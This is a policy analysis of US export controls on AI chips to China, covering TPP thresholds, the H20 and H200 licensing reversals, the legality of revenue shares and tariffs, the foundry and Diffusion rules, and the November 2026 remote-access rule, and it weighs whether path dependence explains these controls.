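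### Twelve million TPP in chips

The November 2026 rule applies TPP to data centers rather than individual chips. It covers those that supply more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies based in China or the other countries it lists, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Operators must add up the computing power of data centers that work as a unit, even when only a digital link connects them.

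The next table converts the limit into chips. B200 and B300 are chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H200's.

| Chip | TPP | Most chips within the limit | Full eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 94 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 333 | 41 |
| B300 | about 56,000 | 214 | 26 |

The B200 figure is based on 4.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second and the B300 figure on 14 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, though Nvidia's specifications vary somewhat between versions. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated that the January 2026 change would narrow the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The B300's TPP of 56,000 fits their results, since it is about 23.6 times that of the H20 and 3.54 times that of the H200.

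Suppose a company uses the full 12,000,000 TPP allowed to train a model with 16-bit operations and achieves 40 percent of peak speed. It would perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and take about 13 months to reach 10²⁵ operations, the level above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The limit would therefore slow a Chinese company that wanted to train a very large model in one data center, but leave it plenty of computing power for smaller ones.

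Unlike the older measures, which excluded ordinary networks, the new total includes computers in separate buildings. This addresses the weakness that clusters had exposed in the supercomputer controls. But like the supercomputer thresholds, the limit is a fixed number. If the fastest chips keep doubling in speed every 1.43 years (about 17 months), the number of new chips that fit within the limit will halve over the same period.

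The limit also follows the boundaries of 3A090. The data center control covers processors classified there and computers that contain them, but not the memory in 3A090.c. A data center that used only H20s would have no covered processors, even though 5,068 H20s would exceed 12,000,000 TPP.

### Correcting errors or following a path

So far, BIS has repeatedly defined a controlled chip, seen Nvidia design one just outside the definition, and then changed the rules again. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, records that the United States tightened the 2022 controls in October 2023 and December 2024.

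Much of this looks like ordinary correction of mistakes. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* described the 2023 rules as closing loopholes and mentioned press reports that updates would follow at least once a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) similarly said the November 2026 rule was meant to keep companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. Officials have also defended change itself, as when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in a January 2026 bureau statement that controls "should evolve with changes in technology".

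Officials dropped the connection test after a year because using it revealed a fault, whereas Pierson's theory would predict that it would become entrenched. The first definition influenced which chips Nvidia designed, and therefore which gaps BIS had to close, but that is not path dependence in Pierson's strict sense.

The case for path dependence is stronger for the parts of the 2022 definition that stayed. The 2023 rule kept the entry number, the figure of 4,800, and the example of a chip that reaches it, with 600 trillion 8-bit or 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. It also added paragraphs to nine other ECCNs for products that meet the thresholds in 3A090. Officials later added high-bandwidth memory to 3A090 and wrote both 2026 rules in terms of TPP.

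Each of these additions makes it harder to switch to a different unit. One company told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the 2022 rule affected tens of millions of components, programs and other items, all needing some kind of analysis or marking. In 2023, when foreign manufacturers complained about complicated new criteria for products made abroad, BIS expected the problem to lessen as they became familiar with the criteria and built them into their compliance programs, which is the learning effect Pierson describes.

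Still, reusing a definition is weak evidence of path dependence if the definition works, and TPP is a reasonably good measure of a chip's usefulness for training. The 4,800 threshold also did not prevent BIS from controlling weaker chips, since the 2023 revision covered chips with a TPP as low as 1,600.

Path dependence is harder to show for inference. By January 2026, BIS was using TPP and memory bandwidth together to sort license applications. It could have added a similar test to 3A090 to cover the H20. However, the January rule made it easier to sell some chips to China, so officials may not have wanted a wider classification. A policy choice explains the H20's absence from 3A090 at least as well as the difficulty of changing the definition does.

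The January rule also weakened one practical argument for TPP, that officials need a figure they can check without running a chip. The rule requires independent US laboratories to confirm a chip's specifications before shipment, and these laboratories could presumably also time the chip on real AI programs. This might not produce a better rule, because benchmark results depend on software, as experts found when they looked for a replacement for MTOPS in 2000. There is also no known case of BIS trying to replace TPP and giving up because of the cost. Such a case would be much stronger evidence of lock-in than TPP's repeated use.

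## How licensing for China changed while the classification stayed

A chip's classification determines whether it needs a license, but officials decide how to rule on each application. In April 2025 the US government stopped sales to China of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for that market. By August it was licensing the H20 in return for a promised share of the revenue. In January 2026 it eased licensing for the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's processing performance. None of these decisions changed the definition in ECCN 3A090.

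### The H20 letter and its reversal

Nvidia could at first sell the H20 in China without a license because the chip fell outside 3A090. In April 2025 the government told the company that it now needed one, according to a regulatory filing (Nvidia, 2025). The requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its connection speed or a combination of the two. It applied to exports to China and the other countries in Country Group D:5, and to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent there. Officials said the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and on April 14 they said the requirement would last indefinitely. The same restriction covered AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*).

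BIS could stop these sales without the classification. The letter used connection speed and memory bandwidth, neither of which was a criterion for processors under 3A090 at the time.

Nvidia warned that it could lose up to $5.5 billion on unsold H20s and supplies it had already committed to buy. It eventually took a charge of $4.5 billion, according to a summary of the company's accounts by Game Industry Library (2025). Staying below the published limits did not protect the company once officials changed their minds.

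The government reversed the policy about three months later. In July Nvidia announced it would resume H20 sales with White House approval. A few weeks later, Egypt Independent reported, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their chip sales to China in exchange for licenses. The agreement followed a meeting between President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The license requirement was still in force that August, but Nvidia said in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the government had begun reviewing applications in late July and had since granted licenses for some Chinese customers.

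BIS did not put the 15 percent into a regulation that summer. Nvidia wrote in a filing quoted by Capital Brief that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving the money. It also wrote that it had not yet shipped any H20s under the new licenses. Egypt Independent attributed the delay to the lack of published guidelines on the payment.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, thought the company could sell $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the following quarter if geopolitical problems eased. It sold about $50 million worth, according to a summary of Nvidia's next earnings call. The government's 15 percent share would have been $7.5 million.

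### The H200 decision and the January 2026 rule

President Trump discussed chip purchases with Chinese President Xi Jinping at a summit in South Korea in October 2025. Trump said they had not discussed Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced generation, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). JD Supra reports that on December 8 he announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent share.

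Unlike the H20, the H200 clearly fell under 3A090, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to send it to China under a presumption of denial. The January 2026 rule replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for the H200 and other chips below the rule's limits on total processing performance and memory bandwidth. BIS made this change by amending its rules on review policy and license applications, without changing the control list.

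The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and the exporter has to meet a long list of conditions. Among other things, it must show that:

- exports will not delay orders from US customers or divert factory capacity from chips for them;
- the total processing performance of the chips it sends to China and Macau will be at most half of what it has shipped to US customers for the same product;
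- neither the buyer nor anyone with remote access to the chips is a military user;
- the buyer screens its cloud customers, and will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to users that the license does not cover.

The second condition limits a chip's shipments to China to half its shipments to US customers since launch, so the limit rises with US sales. If Nvidia had shipped 800,000 H200s to US customers, it could send up to 400,000 to China. An application that does not meet the conditions is still subject to the presumption of denial.

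The licensing policy depends on where the chips ship from and where they go. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data center in Shanghai can get case-by-case review, but the same company faces a presumption of denial if its data center is in Malaysia. The chips must also ship from the United States. Covington (2026) notes that identical chips shipped from third countries remain under the presumption of denial.

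That last restriction matters because the January rule does not mention any payment. The government arranged to collect its 25 percent through a tariff instead. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) reports that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the licensing rule. The two measures work together as follows:

1. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the H200 for Nvidia.
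2. Nvidia brings the chips into the United States and pays the 25 percent tariff.
3. An independent US laboratory tests a sample from each shipment.
4. Nvidia exports the chips to China under its license.

If BIS allowed direct shipments from Taiwan, the chips would never enter the United States and Nvidia would owe no import tariff.

### Can the government charge for a license?

Under the Constitution's Export Clause, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court held that the government could not collect a harbor tax on exports because the tax, which was based on cargo value, did not fairly match the services exporters used. The 15 percent share of H20 revenue had the same weakness, since it depended on sales rather than the cost of reviewing applications. The Export Control Reform Act separately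 bars fees for submitting, processing or considering a license application.

The government could argue that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay, so the money is part of a bargain and not a tax. It could also argue that the ban on fees covers only the handling of applications, not the proceeds of later sales. The first argument looks weak, because nobody else could issue the licenses and the companies had no other legal way to make the sales. The second is harder to dismiss on the wording of the act, but it doesn't answer the constitutional objection.

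The companies with the clearest right to sue wanted the licenses, which is a practical difficulty for any legal challenge. Nvidia still warned investors that a request for a share of its revenue "may subject us to litigation" and could help competitors that did not have to pay, according to Fortune (2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the deal as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China.

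The change from a share of revenue to a 25 percent tariff makes a successful legal challenge less likely but does not rule one out. The tariff applies to imports, which the Export Clause does not cover, and it rests on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the President restrict imports that threaten national security. Critics can argue that a tariff on chips that are only passing through the United States on their way to China is in effect an export tax. President Trump had announced the 25 percent as a condition for allowing the sales. It is also odd to treat a chip's brief stay in an American laboratory as a security threat.

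### What the House records show

Export license records are normally confidential. On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish some of them. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000 (879,868, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026)). BIS had therefore approved about a quarter of the chips requested, though some of the remaining applications may still have been pending rather than rejected.

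EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) names some of the approved buyers:

| Parent company or buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |

These add up to 572,000 chips, so other buyers account for roughly 308,000. The number 75,000 recurs so often that it looks like a standard maximum per license, although ByteDance and Tencent each reached 150,000 by using two suppliers and a subsidiary.

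The approvals run from December 2025 to May 2026, so BIS seems to have approved some sales before its new review policy took effect on January 15. A presumption of denial does not forbid approval, and it evidently did little to stop approvals once the President had announced a different policy.

The tables, which BIS dated May 11, 2026, mark the transactions as "Approved, not shipped", so they are evidence of what BIS was willing to allow, not of what reached China. EconoTimes adds that the tables cannot show whether companies delivered the chips later or by another route.

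Critics of the policy focused on the buyers. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD appear on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, as Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported. The Pentagon added some approved buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licenses, according to Inquisitr. The January rule excludes military users but defines them by the export regulations rather than the Pentagon's list, so BIS could approve a listed company without breaking its own rule. The committee also alleged that Nvidia had asked to use possible fronts for chip smuggling in some of its sales.

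The approvals were large compared with the remote access BIS later allowed without a license. Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, exporting chips to a data center abroad requires a license once the data center supplies Chinese companies with more than the computing power of 757 H200s. If Alibaba's 75,000 Nvidia chips were H200s, BIS had approved about 99 times that number for one company inside China.

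### Why few chips arrived

US permission did not guarantee sales, because China had begun to limit purchases too. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. China also resisted the H200. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had described China as "rejecting" the chip before BIS published its rule in January 2026.

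China later allowed in some H200s. According to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 over a few months. Another 600,000 or so sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Reuters attributed the restrictions to China's wish to depend less on US technology, even though its companies needed more computing power.

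US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so any chips that Nvidia had lawfully shipped there had already cleared the American controls. Only the Chinese government could still block their delivery to buyers.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. A 25 percent tariff on their full sale price would have brought in about $600 million. The sales cannot have included most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, because $2.4 billion for all of them would be $4,000 each, far less than an H200 costs.

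On November 17 Kress told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast, without explaining why. Nvidia announced no plans to resume shipments. Betz (2026) reported the same halt in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. The halt is stronger evidence than the forecast, because Nvidia's August forecast had also assumed no revenue from data center processors in China, and the company then made the $2.4 billion in sales. It is less clear how many of its licensed chips AMD has delivered.

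By early December there was pressure in Washington to tighten the policy again. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, saying that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, blamed the government as well as Nvidia for past sales. Huang was still defending licensed sales that week as a way to preserve American influence, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

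### A bargaining asset or a weak constraint?

The two chips had opposite classifications, but both went from blocked to licensed:

| Chip and period | Covered by 3A090? | License needed for China? | Official treatment of applications | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20, before April 2025 | No | No | – | None |
| H20, April to late July 2025 | No | Yes, by letter | Review had not begun | None |
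| H20, from August 2025 | No | Yes, by letter | Some approved | 15 percent of revenue expected |
| H200, before January 15, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Presumption of denial | None in force |
| H200, from January 15, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Case-by-case review | 25 percent import tariff |

One reading of this history is that early classification constrains later governments very little. BIS stopped sales of the H20, which was never in 3A090, and approved sales of large numbers of the H200, which was. In both cases the outcome depended on what the President wanted at the time. The legal steps were also quick. The H20 required one letter, and the H200 required a final rule that took effect on publication without prior public comment. If the 2022 classification had locked in a policy of denial, a single announcement should not have been enough to end it.

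The other reading is that the classification gave the government something to bargain with, because a company will accept conditions only if it needs permission. If BIS had removed the H200 from 3A090, Nvidia could have shipped it straight from Taiwan, with no tariff, no laboratory test, no limit tied to US sales and no list of remote users. The license requirement also gave the President a concession to offer Xi. On this reading, the requirement persisted because officials had found new uses for it, which is one way an early choice can outlast its original reason.

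The government's explanations give this reading some support. In 2022 BIS justified the controls by pointing to Chinese weapons and surveillance. President Trump said the new licensing policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Kessler, the head of BIS, said in a BIS statement that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". The condition that protects supplies for US customers has a similar economic purpose, though BIS also presents American leadership in AI as a matter of national security.

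When BIS relaxed the policy, it kept the 3A090 threshold of 4,800 TPP and added a second figure, 21,000 TPP, below which it would consider license applications. It could have raised the 3A090 thresholds until the H200 no longer needed a license, as officials had done for computers in the 1990s. The administration wanted to sell the H200, but it chose to keep the license requirement and with it the power to refuse sales.

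But there are ordinary reasons to keep a license requirement while approving sales. Officials who are unsure how China will use a chip may want to approve sales one buyer at a time and be able to stop quickly. Raising the thresholds would also have ended control over similar chips for other arms-embargoed countries. Rivalry with China continued throughout, so it can explain why the requirement survived without path dependence. BIS is not known to have planned to lift the H200's classification and then dropped the plan because it would lose money or leverage. The sums were small for a government, at most a few million dollars for the H20 and several hundred million in the H200's highest known quarter.

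The two readings are compatible because they concern different parts of the system. The license review policy changed direction within months, which is good evidence against path dependence in that policy. There is weaker evidence for path dependence in the license requirement, which survived under an administration that wanted to sell more chips. The tariff may make the requirement somewhat harder to remove, because the tariff uses the same performance limits and raises money only as long as exporters have to send their chips through the United States.

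## How controls spread from chips to factories, countries and cloud computing

The US government applied the 3A090 classification to more kinds of transactions even as it loosened its licensing policy for China. In 2022 the classification described chips that needed a license for export to China. By November 2026, Taiwanese factories had to consider it before shipping chips to an unknown customer, exporters needed a license to send the same chips to Malaysia, and data centers abroad needed a license to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

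The first extension came in November 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to consider where a buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters, as well as where the chips were going. BIS made this change because a Chinese company could otherwise have bought restricted chips through a subsidiary in a country to which exports needed no license. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (BIS, 2026) notes that the test covered both tiers of chips, 3A090.a and 3A090.b.

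### The foundry rule

Most companies that design AI chips send their designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies, and often a separate company packages and tests the chips. A foundry may not know whether a chip falls under 3A090, because that depends partly on whether the customer will market it for data centers. It also may not know who the customer really is.

Huawei, the Chinese technology company, took advantage of this in 2023 and 2024. It used a front company, Sophgo, to get millions of dies (bare pieces of silicon before packaging) from TSMC for its Ascend AI chips, according to a letter by John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China (*Moolenaar*, 2026).

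BIS responded with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry rule. It reversed the burden of proof. Foundries and packaging companies have to presume that certain advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a and are meant for data centers. An April 2026 rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) lists three ways to overcome the presumption:

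- BIS has approved the company that designed the chip.
- BIS has approved the packaging company that handles it.
- The designer counts as "authorized" because it meets criteria in a note to 3A090.a.

If an unknown company in Singapore orders a chip with a TPP of 1,000, well below every threshold in 3A090, the foundry must still treat it as a 3A090.a chip unless one of these routes is available. The rule thus extended the classification to chips that might not meet its definition.

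A presumption about classification does not by itself create a license requirement, as Elizabeth Warren noted in a July 2026 letter to BIS (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The foundry rule relied on the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had published one day earlier, to impose that requirement.

### The Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

The Diffusion Rule required a license to send 3A090.a chips, and computers containing them, to any country (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion*, 2025). Exceptions and quotas then divided countries into three tiers. According to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), a small circle of close allies could buy freely, China and other embargoed countries stayed cut off, and more than 120 countries in between faced caps on computing power. The rule also covered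 the weights of some advanced AI models.

A worldwide requirement helped enforcement because BIS no longer had to guess which country a smuggler or front company would use next. But it also subjected many friendly countries to a restriction aimed at China.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", as quoted by Kharon. Hawkins reports in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* that the administration promised a replacement and twice drafted one without issuing it. By July 2025 the replacement was in doubt, and Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* noted that not having one would give the President more flexibility in trade talks with China.

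### Did the withdrawal open a gap?

The Diffusion Rule had absorbed part of an older control, so BIS could not set it aside cleanly. The problem arose in three steps:

1. In November 2023 BIS put the headquarters test for all 3A090 chips into § 744.23 of its regulations.
2. In January 2025 the Diffusion Rule moved the test for 3A090.a chips into § 742.6, where it became part of the worldwide license requirement.
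3. In May 2025 BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule's new requirements but left the text in place.

After that, the headquarters test for the most powerful chips appeared only in a provision that BIS had said it was not fully enforcing. Section 744.23 still covered the weaker chips in 3A090.b, so there was less doubt about the rules for them, even though they mattered less.

An anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" drew attention to the problem on May 29, 2026. Two days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published guidance saying that the headquarters test was still in force for these chips. BIS reasoned that the test was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule's new requirements had never applied to it.

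Officials disagreed about whether this clarified the law or changed it. A BIS official told Bloomberg that the loophole had never existed and that any company shipping without a license had broken the rules. Hawkins reports that some other Trump officials and some export control specialists thought the requirement took effect only when BIS announced its position. The disagreement mainly concerned companies that build Nvidia and AMD chips into servers, because the two chipmakers face separate controls on their own sales to Chinese customers anywhere.

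The evidence about how companies behaved is mixed. Some kept applying for licenses, for example to ship Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia, and Nvidia said its partners had always acted as though there was no loophole. The memo alleged that BIS had told one company in writing that it needed no license, but gave no proof, and BIS denied the claim.

Nobody has established how many chips were sold through the gap. One industry source estimated hundreds of thousands, according to The Star's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026), while Hawkins found it unclear whether any had been sold this way. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026) suggested that the gap could explain a 366 percent increase in AI chip shipments to Malaysia, but ordinary data center construction would also have increased shipments.

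BIS probably has the better argument on the text, because the requirement never left the regulations and a promise not to enforce new rules does not obviously cover an old one. But BIS let the uncertainty last for a year, and a company could reasonably have read the announcement the other way. The guidance also let legitimate data center operators keep using chips they already had "until further notice", so BIS was not rushing to act on past sales.

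The episode is modest evidence of path dependence. One of David's conditions for lock-in is that the parts of a system fit together, and here they fitted so closely that dropping one rule cast doubt on another. But BIS restored the headquarters test with only a page of guidance, so the two rules were easy to separate.

### The foundry problem lasted longer

The May guidance did not mention foundries. Saif Khan, who worked on both rules in the Biden administration, argued that BIS had removed the "legal hook" the foundry rule depended on by not enforcing the Diffusion Rule. A foundry might still have to presume that a chip fell under 3A090.a, but that would not matter if 3A090.a chips could be exported to the customer's country without a license.

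BIS disagreed. Its head, Kessler, testified in July that supplying AI chips to a front for a company in a D:5 country "would absolutely be a violation", as TaiwanPlus' *US Lawmakers Press Trump Administration on AI Chip Exports to China* reports. That is true under the headquarters test, but it does not fully answer Khan, because the foundry rule was meant for cases where the foundry does not know its customer is a front.

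The concern was bipartisan. Moolenaar had supported dropping the Diffusion Rule, yet he asked BIS either to confirm that the worldwide license requirement still applied to foundries or to write a separate one for them. He also thought that many semiconductor companies already behaved as if the requirement were in force, which would have limited the damage. Part of the Diffusion Rule had gained defenders among people who disliked the rest of it, though they had a current reason for keeping it, since Huawei had already used this route.

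### The November 2026 rule

BIS replaced the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that it did so without prior notice and comment. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the text. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan (2026), *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

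The limit of 12,000,000 TPP applies to the computing power that a data center supplies to companies covered by the headquarters test. BIS reviews applications to exceed it case by case. The control also applies after delivery. Morrison Foerster explains that if a data center in Thailand starts with local customers and later rents enough capacity to Chinese ones, that change of use can itself require a license. Building a US chip into a foreign-made server does not avoid the control, because BIS did not allow the exemption that US rules often give foreign products with only a small share of American content.

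BIS added the requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The rule also restored the license requirements that applied to China, most of the Middle East and other countries before the Diffusion Rule.

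**Exemptions.** US-headquartered companies are exempt from the requirement for the five countries but not from the data center control, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would still have to watch how much capacity it rents to Chinese customers. The data center control also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because BIS thought these posed less of a threat.

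**Foundries.** Chip designers in countries subject to a license requirement now have fewer ways to overcome the 3A090.a presumption. The rule also partly closes the gap that Warren described. Her letter named Singapore and Malaysia as possible routes for diversion, and both are now subject to a license requirement, so the presumption has an effect there again. Without that requirement, the presumption alone would not oblige a foundry to apply for a license.

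Data centers that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable. That view is understandable because BIS had said for years that renting out computing power was not an export.

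### What survived of the Diffusion Rule

The same document formally rescinded only part of the Diffusion Rule. The table shows which parts BIS removed, according to Gayed, and which it kept, according to Morrison Foerster.

| Part of the Diffusion Rule | After November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|
| License requirement for every country | Removed; requirements now apply to listed countries |
| Country tiers and caps on computing power | Removed |
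| License exceptions for allies and for small amounts of computing power | Removed |
| Entry for model weights | Removed |
| License exception for advanced chip manufacturing | Kept |
| Worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips | Kept |

The most important rule, in the last row, brings foreign-made chips under US law. Before 2025 it covered a narrower set of destinations, but it now applies wherever the chip is going, even if no license is needed. For example, an H200 sent from Taiwan to France falls under US jurisdiction, but France is not on the list of destinations that require a license, so the seller doesn't need one unless the buyer or the use triggers another requirement.

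Because US jurisdiction is already worldwide, officials can extend the controls by adding a country to a list, without establishing again that US law covers chips made in Taiwan. This resembles the process Pierson describes, where each step makes the next one in the same direction easier. Here, the step that made extension easier came from a rule that the current administration had called harmful.

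But the administration also had a practical reason to keep this part. A control on data centers "wherever located" would have large gaps if US law applied to foreign-made chips only in some countries. BIS removed the tiers, the caps and the worldwide license requirement, which had been the most visible features of the Diffusion Rule. They had never taken effect, so few companies had come to rely on them.

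### Is renting a chip an export?

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a grid or cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley Rein describes the history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An export normally means that goods, software or technology leave the country or reach a foreign person, but a customer who rents a chip receives only the results of a computation. BIS similarly held that a foreign user could run programs on American servers without an export taking place, as long as the user could not download the software and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

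These opinions created a large difference between owning a chip and using one. A Chinese company needed a license to buy a single H200 for an office in Singapore, but it could rent thousands from a Singaporean company without a license.

The November rule narrows this difference by making the license requirement for chips depend on what the exporter or the data center operator knows about the eventual users. It keeps the principle behind the opinions and doesn't define remote access as an export, so BIS regulates remote access through the chips used to provide it.

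BIS calls this control "a logical extension of existing controls", which is accurate in several respects. The control applies to the chips in 3A090 and related entries, its headquarters test dates from 2023, and a company can train a model as well on rented chips as on its own. It also had a precedent in the licensing policy of January 2026, which required a buyer in China to screen remote users before it could receive an H200.

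In other respects the rule departs from the earlier controls. The headquarters test asks who is buying the chips, while the new control asks who will use them, possibly years after a sale to somebody else. It also treats renting more leniently than buying:

| What a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia wants | License needed? | How BIS reviews the application |
|---|---|---|
| To buy one H200 | Yes | Presumption of denial |
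| To rent 700 H200s in one data center that has no other customers from D:5 countries or Macau | Not under the data center control | – |
| To rent 800 H200s in that data center | Yes | Case by case |

There are sensible reasons to restrict the purchase of a single chip while allowing the rental of 700, but they do not follow from the earlier policy. BIS could argue that a buyer can move or resell a chip, whereas a data center can cut off a customer. Officials may also have wanted to spare small cloud companies the work of getting a license for every Chinese client.

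The 2009 opinion is a better candidate for path dependence than the chip definition. Officials adopted it before anyone trained large language models, and it shaped the rules for nearly 18 years. When BIS acted, it worked around the opinion, but it may have had little choice if the limit lay in the statute and not in its own interpretation. Some members of Congress seem to have thought the limit was in the statute. In 2025 Michael Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls directly to remote access, which he told Congress the existing controls on physical exports did not cover. The bill had passed the House by mid-November 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

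If the bill becomes law, BIS could regulate the rental itself and would depend less on finding a shipment or transfer of chips to license. Until then, the reach of its cloud rules depends on its control over hardware, so a data center outside US jurisdiction that runs entirely on Chinese chips could serve any customer.

### Megaspeed and the pressure to act

The rule appeared days after a scandal about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplied Chinese customers with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Johnson cites reports that Alice Huang, its former head, helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals with Nvidia. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned over his ties to her the week before the rule appeared, but returned to the post later that month. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI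 chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

Officials had known about the company for much longer. According to the government's own timeline, as given by ABC News, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month, and US agents inspected its sites with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

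The scandal probably explains the rule's timing, and perhaps why Treasury helped write it, but it explains less of the content. Lawler's bill had been in development for more than a year, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* shows that work on the rule was well advanced before the administration announced it. Singapore and Malaysia were obvious choices for the list of countries after Megaspeed, but Brazil was not.

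The allegations also involve two different problems. Renting chips abroad to Chinese companies was generally legal before November 2026, so only a new rule could stop it. Smuggling chips into China was already illegal. If Megaspeed did that, enforcement failed, and a wider license requirement will help only if BIS checks what happens to the chips after they arrive.

### Evasion or path dependence?

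Workarounds explain much of the spread. BIS wrote the foundry rule after Huawei had obtained dies through Sophgo, and the cloud control after Chinese companies had rented large numbers of chips abroad. A government starting afresh in 2026 with the same concern about China would probably want to control all these routes, which counts against path dependence as the main cause. The timing also counts against it, because officials who were simply building on earlier rules would hardly have waited four years after the first chip controls to restrict remote access.

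Path dependence explains more about how BIS closed the routes. Each time, BIS started from 3A090 and added a new condition, even where the old terms fit poorly. TPP, for instance, measures speed, while training a model takes a certain total number of operations. A company that rented 11,000,000 TPP for a year would stay under the data center threshold, yet it could perform about 300 times as many operations as one that exceeded the threshold by renting 13,000,000 TPP for a day.

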